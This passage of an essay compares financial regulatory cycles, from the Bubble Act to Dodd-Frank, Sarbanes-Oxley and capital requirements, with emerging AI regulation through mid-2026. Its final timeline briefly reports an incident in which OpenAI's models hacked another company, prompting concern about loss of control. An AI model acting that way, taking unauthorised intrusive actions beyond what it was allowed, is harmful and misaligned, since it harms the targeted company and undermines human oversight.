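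Coffee describes the Act as an angry response to the crash. Dagher says it came before the crash, and that the backlash was Parliament's decision to keep enforcing it. This timing also complicates Dagher's argument, because a law that restricted new companies at the height of a boom looks countercyclical. Dagher counts it as support for the boom because its purpose was to prop up one company's shares. That is a fair reading, but it depends on a judgement about motives.

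The next great boom began in 1822, when British investors rushed into Latin American bonds and mining companies. One adventurer raised a £600,000 loan for Poyais, a country he had invented. Some legislators wanted stricter enforcement of the Bubble Act, but members of Parliament with stakes in the new companies resisted, and Parliament repealed the act in June 1825. Panic broke out in the last quarter of the year. By the end of 1826, nearly 10% of English banks had failed.

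The repeal came three years into the boom and months before the panic, so it can't have contributed much to either. Historians also dispute whether the Act still restrained anyone by then. The episode is better evidence that booms weaken rules than that weaker rules cause busts.

### The American housing boom

The case that loosening did damage is stronger for the 2008 crisis, because much of the loosening came years earlier and affected products central to the crash. In 1992 Congress told Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, to devote a share of their purchases to affordable housing. The target rose from 30% to 55% by 2007, and the companies bought more securities backed by subprime mortgages. Federal regulators also exempted the banks they supervised from state laws against predatory lending, in some cases as late as 2004.

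In the late 1990s Brooksley Born, who headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, warned about the lack of oversight of derivatives that banks traded privately with each other, and proposed asking for public comment on the issue. The Treasury secretary, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and the head of the securities regulator opposed further regulation. Born resigned in 1999, and in 2000 Congress exempted most such trades from the rules that governed exchanges. The market grew rapidly until 2007. Greenspan was among those who later saw the exemption as a contributor to the crisis.

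Congress passed Dodd-Frank in 2010. By the end of 2015, regulators had finished 267 of the 390 rules it required and had not yet proposed 83. By early 2017, the stock market was at a record high and a new administration had promised to dismantle the law.

### Sweden, and the booms nobody remembers

Sweden fits the pattern worst. Its government removed ceilings on bank lending and interest rates in 1985, and credit grew at a record pace. House prices doubled over the 1980s, and Stockholm office prices quadrupled. After the crash, loan losses came to about 12% of annual output. But Dagher finds little evidence that supervision had weakened, that bankers had dictated the reforms or that the government had deliberately encouraged the boom. The response to the crash was also restrained: government and opposition cooperated, Parliament set up an independent authority to support the banks, and liberalisation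 continued under closer oversight.

Dagher suggests that strong institutions and low corruption protected Sweden from the worst of the cycle, and Dagher's shorter account treats the episode as a milder regulatory cycle. Sweden still had a very expensive crisis, so a country can have the bust without the political decay that Coffee and Gerding describe. An unsustainable exchange-rate policy helped cause the crisis, and the deregulation was arguably sensible modernisation that banks were not ready for.

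The larger problem is that Dagher picked booms that ended in disaster. Most credit booms don't lead to a banking crisis, and if governments loosened rules just as often in the booms that ended without one, loosening would be a poor sign of danger. Researchers would need a record of regulation in those booms to settle the point.

Dagher also had to judge most of the changes from other scholars' accounts, because regulation is hard to measure. Budgets and staff numbers help in some countries but mislead in others, because a well-staffed regulator can still choose not to intervene. Spending on staff at Ireland's central bank rose throughout the boom, while the government openly favoured light-touch supervision.

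Dagher's definition also applies whether or not a policy was a good idea. The McFadden Act of 1927, which gave American national banks more freedom to open branches, counts as pro-cyclical because of its timing, though Dagher says few would contest its merits. The ten cases therefore support the claim that governments tend to loosen rules before crashes. The claim that loosening causes most of the damage depends on details such as those of Born and derivatives, where one can trace a particular weakness to a particular decision.

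### Why a competent politician might go too far

Public mood alone could produce a regulatory cycle if voters want lighter rules when finance seems safe and stricter ones when it doesn't. Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022) built a model in which elections amplify these swings, even though there are no lobbyists and politicians care about the public's welfare as well as keeping their jobs.

In the model, a politician limits the share of a bank's assets that can go into a risky investment. The bank always goes up to the limit, because its owners can lose no more than their capital. The best limit is the one at which a recession would exactly use up that capital:

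best limit = capital ÷ loss rate in a recession

Suppose capital is 8% of assets. The best limit on the investment is 40% of assets if it would lose 20% of its value in a recession, and 20% of assets if it would lose 40% of its value. A competent politician knows which loss to expect. Voters and incompetent politicians know only how likely each loss is, so an incompetent politician picks 40% when the public is optimistic and 20% when it is pessimistic. Before the election, voters see the limit but not the losses.

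Suppose the public is optimistic and a competent politician knows that the loss would indeed be 20%. The right limit is 40%, but an incompetent politician would choose that too, so it wins no credit with voters. The competent politician therefore sets a looser limit, say 45%. An incompetent one won't copy this, because the loss might turn out to be 40% and the expected harm outweighs the extra votes. Voters can then tell the two apart, but in a recession the bank would lose 9, more than its capital of 8. After a crisis, the same incentive leads a competent politician who knows that losses would be large to set the limit below 20%.

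The model explains overshooting in both directions, but it doesn't fully explain the 2008 crisis. A competent politician who knows that the risks are high never loosens too far. If the public is optimistic enough, this politician can set the correct limit of 20%, which an incompetent politician would be afraid to copy. The most dangerous combination, a loose limit and large hidden losses, comes from incompetent politicians who follow the public mood.

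Almasi and colleagues also argue that political polarisation makes the problem worse. When party loyalty matters little, a reputation for competence is worth so many votes that incompetent politicians would copy almost any limit, so the limit no longer signals competence. But their equations also imply that once the signal does work, more polarisation makes the overshoot smaller, because incompetent politicians have less to gain from copying. The model fits the milder Nordic cycles if politicians there care more about public welfare relative to winning office, but they don't test this against data.

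### Preparing AI laws before an incident

Some people who worry about severe AI risks reason much as Coffee does. AI developers are few, rich and well organised, while the people an accident might harm are scattered and mostly focused on other things. On this view, strong AI laws will pass only in the short period after a "warning shot", an incident serious enough to alarm the public but not so serious that it is too late to respond. They therefore want draft laws and emergency plans ready beforehand.

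Banking offers some support for this. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd-Frank created in 2010, grew out of an article that Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, published in 2007, so the idea was already available when Congress wanted one. There can also be little time to develop new ideas after a crisis. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, less than a year after the energy company Enron collapsed.

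The failed bonus rules suggest that such a draft should spell out its requirements. Congress stated a goal and left the details to regulators, who then negotiated with the industry for years after the public had stopped watching. An AI law that ordered "appropriate testing" and left an agency to define it later could fail the same way. Writing the tests into the law would avoid that, but could lock in tests that soon go out of date. Early drafting also doesn't guarantee that a law will last, since the consumer bureau was drafted early and still became one of the main targets of the retreat from Dodd-Frank.

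Sceptics doubt that a warning shot would work as planned, partly because people may not recognise it. When a bank collapses, nobody disputes that it has failed, but when an AI system does something harmful, its developer can often blame a user, a software bug or an artificial test. The public could also get used to a series of small incidents.

Even an event that everyone recognises may lead to little action, or to the wrong action. Sceptics point to Covid-19, which killed millions of people but did not lead to an international ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Coffee notes that the American public clearly disliked bailouts after 2008. Congress restricted them, although a bailout may be the soundest way to stop one bank's failure from spreading. Similarly, an AI-assisted fraud might lead to a law about fraud, while a carefully drafted bill on dangerous capabilities was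 not taken up.

The AI industry may also not be weak after an incident, when rules would tighten, because an incident need not end the AI race. Banks came out of 2008 discredited and dependent on public money, but an AI developer could keep its revenue and argue that slowing down would help a less careful rival.

These doubts are a stronger argument against waiting for an incident than against preparing for one, since drafting a bill takes few resources and one bill can cover several kinds of accident. But companies can prepare too. The South Sea Company used alarm about speculative ventures to get a law against its competitors, and a large AI developer with a bill ready could ask for safety rules that it already meets and smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

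## The view that hasty rules after a crisis do the damage

Coffee treats the period after a crash as a rare chance to pass strong rules. Other scholars agree that this is when such rules pass but think it is the worst time to write them, because legislators are under the most pressure to act when they know least about what went wrong. These scholars argue that the resulting laws are badly aimed and outlast the panic by decades.

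### Legislating with little information

Romano, a Yale law professor, sets out the argument in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014). After a crisis, a legislator who wants to be re-elected finds it easier to defend doing something than doing nothing. Nobody yet understands the crisis, and there is no time to design a remedy, so Congress adopts proposals that advocates have been promoting for years, often as answers to other problems. Some turn out to be mistakes, but they survive because repeal needs the House, the Senate and usually the president to agree, which gives opponents many chances to block it. Romano calls this pattern the "iron law" of financial regulation. Ribstein described a similar cycle of boom, bubble, bust and regulation in *Bubble Laws* (2003).

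Crisis laws often leave the details to regulators. In Coffee's view, this is when industry gradually weakens a law. Romano suspects that delegation also suits legislators, who can take credit for acting and blame the regulators if the rules fail. By the first anniversary of the Dodd-Frank Act, regulators had missed 104 of its deadlines.

There is good evidence that new rules tend to follow crises. Banner (1997), in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, surveyed three centuries of English and American history and attributed new securities regulation to crashes. Saka, Ji and De Grauwe (2020), in *Financial Policymaking after Crises*, examined financial rules in 94 countries from 1973 to 2015 and found that governments tended to tighten control after a crisis, but only in democracies, which suggests that voters demand it. However, democratic leaders who could not run again because of term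 limits were more likely to intervene than those who could. This fits poorly with Romano's account, in which the wish for re-election drives the haste.

In *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano (2024) tested whether crisis laws also lead to more regulation than other laws do, using 25 major American banking statutes. Ten count as crisis laws because Congress passed them during, or within two years after, the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis of 1984–91 or the global financial crisis. Romano measured regulation by counting restrictive words, such as "shall" and "must", in federal banking regulations. In the year after a crisis law, the count grew by 17% on average, compared with 3% after other laws. This comparison covers only six crisis laws and eleven others because Romano left out laws that followed too closely on one another.

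The rulebook can also grow without a crisis. The count rose by about 10% a year between 1961 and 1976, when there was no major banking crisis, but by only about 2% a year around the savings and loan crisis. The count also doesn't measure whether the regulation is any good.

Romano acknowledges that counting words misses changes in enforcement. This helps explain why Romano finds that rules accumulate while Coffee finds that they weaken. The 2018 increase in Dodd-Frank's size threshold, for example, freed many banks from the stricter regime by changing a single number.

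### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Romano points out in *Quack Corporate Governance* that, until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, federal securities law had mainly required companies to disclose information. The act, which followed accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies, also set rules for how companies were run. It required audit committees made up of independent directors and limited the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. It also required companies to report on their internal controls (the procedures that keep their accounts accurate) and to have auditors check those reports.

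Reformers had long wanted such measures. Romano argues that the research available in 2002 gave little reason to think the measures would improve companies' performance or prevent failed audits, and that later research gave even less.

The rule on internal controls is the clearest example of a ready-made remedy. Congress copied it from a 1991 banking law, under which the auditor's report was part of bank supervisors' regular examinations. According to Romano, nobody analysed whether the rule would suit public companies of every size. It proved costly, and it took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from the auditor's check. The securities regulator had not granted a permanent exemption, so Congress had to correct the rule in Dodd-Frank, which was also a crisis law.

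The economist Oliver Hart (2009), in *Regulation and Sarbanes-Oxley*, also concludes that the act met a public need for action and did not rest on sound principles. In a CIO Insight interview, *Larry Ribstein on the Holes in SOX*, Ribstein went further and questioned whether the act had any benefits. He thought investors and existing law would have made companies guard against fraud anyway. He suggested that the rise in companies having to correct their past accounts might show the act was failing. The rise could equally show that auditors were catching errors they used to miss.

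Romano also notes that the reforms apparently did nothing to help financial companies survive the 2007–09 crisis. This is a weaker criticism, because Congress wrote the act to prevent accounting fraud, not risky lending. Romano's case against the act covers only the rules on how companies govern themselves and leaves aside the new board that oversees auditors. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* disputes the idea that Congress simply enacts ready-made proposals, since they rarely pass without substantial changes.

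Romano's own account of the Basel accords suggests that haste is only part of the problem. Experts negotiated Basel II from 1998 to 2004, with little publicity and no banking crisis at home to hurry them. Yet Romano blames the accords for making the global crisis worse. Their low risk weights for mortgages encouraged banks in many countries to hold the same assets, so the banks lost money together. Romano thinks this happened because firms adapt to rules in ways nobody can predict. If so, regulators will make mistakes even in calm times and need a way to correct them.

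McDonnell points out that this view assumes lightly regulated markets work fairly well. Someone who thinks such markets are prone to collapse will be more willing to accept flawed rules to avoid having too few.

### Laws that expire

Romano's main remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature passes it again. Romano suggests that financial laws passed in a crisis expire after five or six years, when people should better understand both the crisis and the law's effects.

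A date alone might lead to only a token review. The law would therefore also state the criteria for judging its effects, such as whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. A panel of independent experts would review the law and recommend renewing, revising or repealing it. Congress would then have to vote, even if its committees preferred to let the matter drop.

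In the 1970s, 35 American states passed sunset laws that required reviews of their agencies. The few studies of these reviews are mostly favourable, though they rely largely on qualitative evidence. States closed some agencies, none of them major, and improved how others worked. Several states later gave up the reviews because legislators lacked the time. In 1974 Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the derivatives regulator that Brooksley Born later headed, with an expiry date, and it has kept renewing the agency.

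Romano thinks legislators avoid sunset clauses because they don't want a later Congress to undo their work, especially when a law carries their names. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which expanded police powers after the September 11 attacks, bore no legislator's name, and enough members of both parties were uneasy about it to include a sunset clause. Sarbanes-Oxley, passed less than a year later, had no such clause.

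Romano also wants regulators to experiment. An agency could try a rule on a small group of firms and extend it only if independent experts found that the benefits outweighed the costs. A country could also depart from the Basel standards after giving a committee of other regulators a forecast of the effects. The committee would have to agree unless it found concrete evidence that the change would make the financial system less stable, and it could withdraw its approval later. But concrete evidence of danger is hard to find during a boom, so the procedure could become another way to loosen the rules.

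### Whether a sunset helps the industry

Coffee objects that a sunset clause would let banks that could not stop a popular bill just after a crash try to stop its renewal years later, when few people were watching. He also thinks sunsets are unnecessary, because regulators usually soften or remove the flaws in crisis laws fairly quickly and can grant exemptions themselves. He adds that Romano criticises Congress for acting without evidence and then proposes a remedy with little evidence behind it.

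In reply, Romano cites the states' experience and argues that banks face well-organised opponents, including labour unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers, who lobby in quiet times too. Romano adds that businesses disagree among themselves, as large and small companies did over Sarbanes-Oxley, and that a renewal debate in Congress would be more public than an agency's technical decisions, so no single group could easily control it.

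Romano also calls Coffee inconsistent for trusting agencies to fix bad rules while claiming that industry pressure leads them to gut good ones. But both can be true, because an agency under pressure from banks would weaken whatever rules the banks disliked, good or bad.

The argument about publicity is better, but it depends on people paying attention, and Romano accepts that voters will probably have other concerns by the time of the review. Another problem is that a law with a sunset clause lapses if Congress does nothing. Romano complains that bad laws survive because American legislation is so easy to block, but with a sunset clause this would also cause good laws to lapse.

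Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, rejected sunsets on these grounds. He proposed a compulsory review and a guaranteed vote, with the existing programme continuing unless Congress voted to change it. Romano would keep the expiry date but limit debate, so that a minority could not block renewal. Breyer's version seems safer for rules meant to prevent rare disasters, because in years when nothing goes wrong it is hard to show that they help.

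### Hasty rules for AI

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) looks for lessons for AI in older technologies. In April 1838, the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. That July, Congress passed a safety law that required inspections but did not define what counted as safe. The law left local judges to appoint the inspectors.

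In 1852 at least 70 people died in the wreck of the *Henry Clay*, and 33 days later Congress passed a more detailed law that required boiler tests and licences for pilots and engineers. Steamboats became safer, but local officials enforced the rules unevenly. In 1865 the *Sultana*, overloaded and running on a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed an estimated 1,700 people. Congress set up a national inspection service in 1871.

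Haste produced a poor law in 1838, as Romano would expect. But the law was too weak rather than too strict, and Congress improved it after later disasters. A compulsory review might have led to the same improvements before more people died.

Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865 fits Romano's theory better. It required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and it set speed limits of four miles per hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament was thinking of steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons, some of which had been in fatal accidents. The restrictions also applied to the much lighter cars of the 1880s and 1890s, until Parliament lifted them in 1896. Critics say Britain lost its early lead in cars as a result, though Lindsey does not try to prove it. AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) concludes from this that regulators facing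 a new technology tend to use remedies for dangers they already know, in this case a runaway horse.

Large companies can also turn public alarm to their advantage. In 1906, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants. The biggest packers had opposed federal inspection, but they came to support it as a way to win back customers. They also got taxpayers to cover the cost of inspection, and the new requirements made it harder for smaller firms to compete.

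David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar charge about AI in October 2025. He accused the AI developer Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He said Anthropic was spreading fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups. Anthropic denied this and pointed out that it had backed a California law that exempted smaller developers. A selfish company can support a sensible rule, so it is more useful to ask who would bear the rule's costs than why a company supports it.

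Legislators can protect start-ups by applying a law only to the largest models, but this can leave dangerous ones out. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million and used about 3% of the bill's computing threshold. Lindsey notes that R1 beat frontier models from a few months earlier on one test of general ability. SB 1047 was an attempt to prevent harm in advance, so rules written before a disaster can also fail to cover the models they should.

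### Acting on incomplete evidence

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, describe an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety. Rules based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared or too late to prevent the harm.

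They recommend that policymakers also use evidence from simulations, from tests that try to make a model misbehave and from the history of other industries. Policymakers don't have to wait for harm, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be devastating.

Bommasani and colleagues also favour rules that produce evidence. Such rules could require developers to publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and could protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models. This partly addresses Romano's concern, because a duty to report is less likely to be a damaging mistake than a duty to use a particular safeguard, and the reports can show whether stricter rules are needed. But reporting alone prevents less harm in the meantime.

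Waiting for conclusive evidence can also do harm. Strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the United States did not require even a mild warning on cigarette packets until 1966. Tobacco companies had confirmed the danger in their own research while publicly stressing the uncertainty. Legislators do not always reach the shared understanding that Romano wants them to wait for, especially when the regulated companies hold most of the information. AI developers also know more about their models than anyone else does.

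Delay can also make a problem harder to fix. In 1988, a self-copying program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, infected between 5% and 10% of the computers on the internet within a day. Researchers had known for years about the kinds of weaknesses it exploited. The government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses remained and became harder to remove as the network grew.

Neither the Red Flag Act nor the cases of tobacco and the Morris worm are a representative sample, because some writers pick cases in which haste did harm and others pick cases in which delay did. How easily each mistake could be reversed is a better guide. Parliament repealed the Red Flag Act after 31 years, but nobody could undo the deaths from smoking.

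Some AI rules will need regular updating whatever their origin. SB 1047 would have let officials change its computing threshold from 2027, but not lower its $100 million cost threshold as training became cheaper. A sunset clause would force legislators to revisit such details. But competition may continue after an AI incident, so the law could expire when companies and governments were most afraid of falling behind. A review like Breyer's would avoid that risk by keeping the law in force. Several years of incident reports would also give the reviewers better evidence than the original legislators had.

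## The view that both ends err and the rule should correct itself

Coffee thinks the loosening of rules in booms causes most of the damage, and Romano blames the haste that follows crises. McDonnell treats these views as two of three possible models of the regulatory cycle. In the third, which McDonnell prefers, governments err in both phases but the long-run level of regulation is roughly right.

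| | Loosening in booms does the damage (Coffee) | Haste after crises does the damage (Romano) | Both phases err (McDonnell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is organised in normal times | Mainly the financial industry | Groups on both sides | Mainly the financial industry |
| Lawmaking after a crisis | Reflects the public interest | Ill-informed and too strict | Hasty and badly timed, but often useful |
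| Lightly regulated markets | Deeply unstable | Work well | Unstable |
| Designing good rules | Manageable | Very hard | Hard |
| Long-run level of regulation | Too weak | Too strong | Roughly right |

People's views of crisis laws depend largely on how they think politics normally works. If they think groups on both sides already lobby in quiet years, they will expect a wave of public anger to upset a fair balance and lead to bad rules. But if they think the industry usually lobbies regulators unopposed, they will see the same anger as providing the missing opposition.

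Besides unions, pension funds and trial lawyers, Romano's side can point to established firms that may want rules to keep out newcomers, retailers that want caps on card fees, and officials who gain influence as their agencies grow. Coffee's side can reply that such groups lose interest when everyone is making money. In the late 1970s, American savings and loan associations came under pressure from money market funds, a new rival for people's savings. The associations pushed to remove the limits on themselves rather than campaign for limits on the funds, and the risks they then took eventually led to their collapse.

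### Wrong at each stage, right on average

McDonnell argues from American history. The deregulation that began around 1970 is hard to reconcile with the idea that rules only accumulate, especially if regulators' failure to respond to new products counts as deregulation. Yet even after three decades of loosening, the United States had far more financial regulation than before the New Deal of the 1930s, so the laws passed in response to crises had not disappeared either.

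Some of those laws worked well. Congress created the Federal Reserve after the Panic of 1907, and in 1933 it created deposit insurance, which McDonnell credits with ending contagious runs on ordinary banks. Others were mistakes, such as a ceiling on the interest that banks could pay depositors. McDonnell also sees little justification for separating commercial from investment banking, though some leading economists disagree. Governments largely removed the interest ceiling and the separation during the long loosening. On this account, governments can pass rules after a crisis that ordinary politics would block, then remove the ones that turned out badly during a boom.

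An average can hide large errors, and McDonnell suggests two ways to add them up. Suppose one could measure how far each rule is from its ideal strictness:

E = Σ (actual − ideal)

S = Σ (actual − ideal)²

A rule that is too strict offsets one that is too lax in E, but not in S, because squaring makes every error positive. If one rule is 3 points too strict and another is 3 points too lax, E is 0 and S is 18. If each is off by only 1 point, E is still 0 but S is 2. McDonnell concludes that E has been small over the long run but that the evidence on S is mixed.

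A capital requirement that is 4 points too low before a crash and 4 points too high afterwards is right on average, but raising it later can't rescue the banks that have already failed. Gorton and Zhang (2025), in *Why Financial Crises Recur*, cite an estimate that the 2007–08 crisis cost the United States as much as $30 trillion, and add that economies do not return to their earlier growth trend after a crisis. McDonnell accepts that badly timed regulation probably makes crises come sooner, and ranks the whole pattern as "at most third best".

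The history doesn't perfectly fit the claim that governments get the timing of regulation wrong. In 2012, with the financial crisis still recent, Congress loosened securities regulation in the JOBS Act, which McDonnell calls a "rather striking counterexample". But the timing claim is better supported than the theory's claim about the long-run level of regulation. Nobody has an independent measure of the ideal level, and McDonnell concedes that analysts tend to find in the evidence what they already believe. The timing claim is enough by itself to justify looking for a counter-cyclical rule.

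### High in good times, usable in bad ones

Hanson and colleagues argue for such a rule from the standpoint of macroprudential policy, which is regulation that aims to keep the whole financial system stable, not each firm alone. From that standpoint, the main danger is that many banks will shrink at once.

Banks could avoid this by building up more capital beforehand, but each has too little incentive to do so. When Bank A borrows more, it becomes more likely to have to sell assets in a crisis, which would lower the value of the same assets at Bank B. Bank A benefits from cheap borrowing and ignores the cost to Bank B. This argument doesn't depend on deposit insurance, so it also applies to hedge funds and other firms that buy risky assets with short-term debt.

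Lowering the capital requirement in a bust achieves little if creditors insist on more than the regulator does. In early 2010, the four largest American banks had capital averaging 10.7% of risk-weighted assets, on a measure where regulators required only 6% for a bank to count as "well capitalized". The requirement in good times therefore has to exceed what creditors will demand in bad times. If they will demand 8%, and a bank should be able to lose 4% of its assets without shrinking, the requirement beforehand must be at least 12%. American banks lost closer to 7% of assets between 2007 and 2010, which would raise that minimum to 15%.

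Many people believe that regulators adopted this approach after 2008. Kress and Zhang (2024), in *The Macroprudential Myth*, doubt that they really did.

### High at all times

The rival remedy is a capital requirement so high that nobody needs to adjust it. Its best-known advocates, the economists Admati and Hellwig (2019), list the objections they consider flawed, starting with the idea that capital is money a bank sets aside, and say that nothing they have heard has changed their recommendations.

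The most common objection is that a bank relying more on owners' money would have to charge more for its loans, because owners expect a higher return than depositors do. Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues replied in a paper first written in 2010 that part of the owners' return compensates them for risk, and this compensation falls when the bank borrows less.

Suppose a bank earns 5 a year on 100 of loans and pays 4% on its debt. With 8 of capital, it pays 3.68 in interest and has 1.32 left for its owners, a return of 16.5%. With 24 of capital, it pays 3.04 and has 1.96 left, a return of 8.2%. If the owners still insisted on 16.5%, the bank would have to earn 7 instead of 5. But they now run much less risk, since a loss of 4 would wipe out a sixth of their money instead of half.

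In practice more capital does cost banks something, mainly because they can deduct interest but not dividends from their taxable profits. Hanson and colleagues estimated that ten extra percentage points of capital would raise loan rates by about 0.25 points, or 0.35 if short-term debt is unusually cheap. Admati and colleagues add that the extra tax is not a cost to society, because the government receives it.

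Hanson and colleagues argue that banks fight hard against higher requirements, even though the cost is small, because cheap funding is often a bank's main advantage, and a disadvantage of even 0.2 percentage points could lose it most of its business. They worry more that lending will move to firms outside the rules than that loans will become more expensive. Both remedies carry that risk unless regulators also limit borrowing by those firms.

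### The two remedies compared

Suppose a bank has 100 of loans in a good year and loses 4 in the bad year that follows, which leaves 96. It can't raise new capital, and its creditors won't accept less than 8%. The 24% figure only illustrates a high constant requirement.

| Requirement | Capital before the loss | Capital after the loss | Loans that capital supports | Cut in lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
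| 8% in both years | 8 | 4 | 50 | 46 |
| 12%, lowered to 8% in the bad year | 12 | 8 | 100 | 0 |
| Meant to vary, but officials miss the boom and leave it at 8% | 8 | 4 | 50 | 46 |
| Meant to vary, but officials leave it at 12% in the bad year | 12 | 8 | 66.7 | 29.3 |
| 24% in both years | 24 | 20 | 83.3 | 12.7 |

The varying requirement protects lending completely with half the capital if officials time it well, but does nothing if they miss the boom. They have to recognise the boom early enough for banks to build up capital, decide how much to ask for, and overcome resistance from an industry that is doing well, though they don't have to predict the date of the crash. Money and Banking's *Time-varying capital requirements* (2014), a commentary by critics of discretion, argues that these difficulties are too great and that the requirement should follow a rule. McDonnell also leans towards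 automatic triggers but doubts that anyone has found a reliable enough measure. Experience gives some support to the doubts about discretion. Kress and Turk's *Rethinking Countercyclical Financial Regulation* (2022) points out that the Federal Reserve never raised its countercyclical buffer during the record expansion of the 2010s.

Setting a constant requirement takes a judgement about how bad trouble could be, but no forecast of when it will come. A constant requirement also preserves more lending when the loss is unexpectedly large, which in this example means above 6. If the loss is 7 instead of 4, the bank that started with 12 of capital can support 62.5 of loans at 8%, while the bank that started with 24 can support 70.8 at 24%. A loss of 12 would leave the first bank with no capital.

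It doesn't stop banks from shrinking, though. At a requirement of 24%, each 1 of loss still reduces the loans a bank can support by about 4, compared with 12.5 at 8%. A regulator could address the remaining shrinkage by telling banks how much capital to raise instead of what ratio to reach. American regulators did this after the stress tests of spring 2009. They told Bank of America to raise $33.5 billion, and any bank that couldn't raise the required amount privately had to take government money, with strict limits on executive pay. The banks raised nearly $60 billion in new shares within weeks. In the example, about 3 of new capital would let the bank keep all 96 of its loans and meet the 24% requirement.

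Both remedies need political will. A government has to impose a high constant requirement once and then refuse to lower it, while lobbyists argue every year that banks have "enough" capital, a claim that Admati (2024) calls misleading. Admati, Pfleiderer and Seru (2026) note in a comment to the Federal Reserve that two proposals in the American loosening that began in 2025 came less than a year apart. A nominally constant requirement can still change with the political cycle, and also with the economic cycle if its risk weights move as they did under Basel II.

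Still, if officials do nothing in a boom, a high constant requirement stays in place, while one that is meant to vary is left too low. This favours starting high, which even some people suspicious of regulation may accept. A 2019 analysis published by the libertarian Cato Institute argues that macroprudential tools can't make up for banks having too little capital to begin with.

Officials could also combine the remedies by setting a high requirement for normal times and having the power only to lower it in a bust. They would no longer need to spot the boom. They could still lower the requirement too early or fail to restore it, but they would have to act in public to weaken it.

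### Paech's case that AI is repeating finance

Paech says governments now regulating AI are in much the same position as bank regulators before 2008, and calls it a "rerun". *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, an OECD working paper (Paech and Cohen, 2026), develops the comparison using cases from the 2008 crisis and digital finance. It finds that regulators in both fields know less than the firms they oversee, struggle to recognise risks to the whole system and adapt their rules too slowly. By the time regulators act, business practices may be hard to change.

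Before 2008, lenders outside the banking rules had grown into a sector of about $60 trillion, largely out of regulators' sight. Paech sees a similar blind spot in AI systems whose workings firms disclose late, only in part, or not at all. Many companies also depend on the same few suppliers of hardware, cloud computing and models, so trouble at one supplier could spread widely. Financial firms that use the same models may make the same trades at the same time.

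Paech proposes three remedies. Regulators should set up reporting duties before anything goes wrong, whereas for derivatives they did so only afterwards. They should have the authority to act on an assessment of future risk without waiting for harm. They should also write their emergency plans in advance. Paech contrasts the improvised handling of the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in 2008 with the more orderly handling of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, which followed prepared procedures. Even in 2023 the authorities had to improvise, deciding over a weekend to protect deposits above the insurance limit.

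Reporting duties and emergency plans resemble a constant capital requirement, because they apply in every phase without anyone having to identify a boom first. The authority to act early is more like a varying requirement and has the same weakness, which is that a regulator who tries to use it can be stopped. More powerful officials blocked Brooksley Born when she sought to regulate derivatives, and a regulator who wanted to restrict an AI model before it had harmed anyone could expect similar opposition during a competitive boom. Reports might help by giving that regulator evidence to show the public.

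Paech thinks delay is harmful in itself. The EU has exempted AI systems already in use before its new deadlines, so each postponement lets companies put more exempt systems into use. The amount of harm depends on how many of those systems turn out to be dangerous, which nobody knows yet.

Paech also notes that financial supervisors could at least agree after 2008 that they wanted stability, while digital regulators have to choose between privacy, competition, free expression and innovation. Technical work can't settle those conflicts, so Paech suggests that governments cooperate where their interests align and accept differences elsewhere. They could also make access to their markets conditional, which would give them some influence over foreign firms.

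This is a serious problem for a self-correcting rule, because its designers have to agree on what it should keep steady. It may be less serious for frontier AI than for digital regulation as a whole, since few governments would object to preventing a catastrophe. But governments can still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much progress they would give up to avoid it. Bank regulators can narrow such disagreements by studying past crises, but AI regulators have no comparable record.

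## Have governments' AI rules followed incidents and competition?

Governments began serious work on rules for general-purpose AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. That gives us only four years of history, compared with three centuries for financial booms, but it is enough for a first check on whether AI rules tighten after visible harm and loosen under competitive pressure. Governments don't always give their real reasons, so the table lists both the stated reason for each step and what happened shortly before it.

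| When | What happened | Direction | Stated reason | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an order on AI safety | Tighter | Speed of AI progress | New capability |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree duties for general-purpose models | Tighter | Risks that cut across many uses | New capability |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Looser | American dominance in AI | Election |
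| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute gets a new name and mission | Looser | Innovation | Election |
| April 2026 | US officials warn banks about Anthropic's Mythos model | No new rule | Risk of cyberattacks | New capability |
| May 2026 | Trump postpones an order on testing models | No change | Lead over China | Rivalry |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs a weaker version | Slightly tighter | National security | New capability |
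| June 12, 2026 | The US restricts two Anthropic models, then relents | Tighter, then looser | Security risk | Newly found flaw |
| July 2026 | The EU delays its duties for high-risk AI | Looser | Late technical standards | Rivalry and late preparation |
| July 2026 | The same EU law bans "nudification" systems | Tighter | Sexual abuse | Incident |
| July–August 2026 | US lawmakers react after OpenAI's models hack another company | No new rule | Loss of control over AI | Incident |
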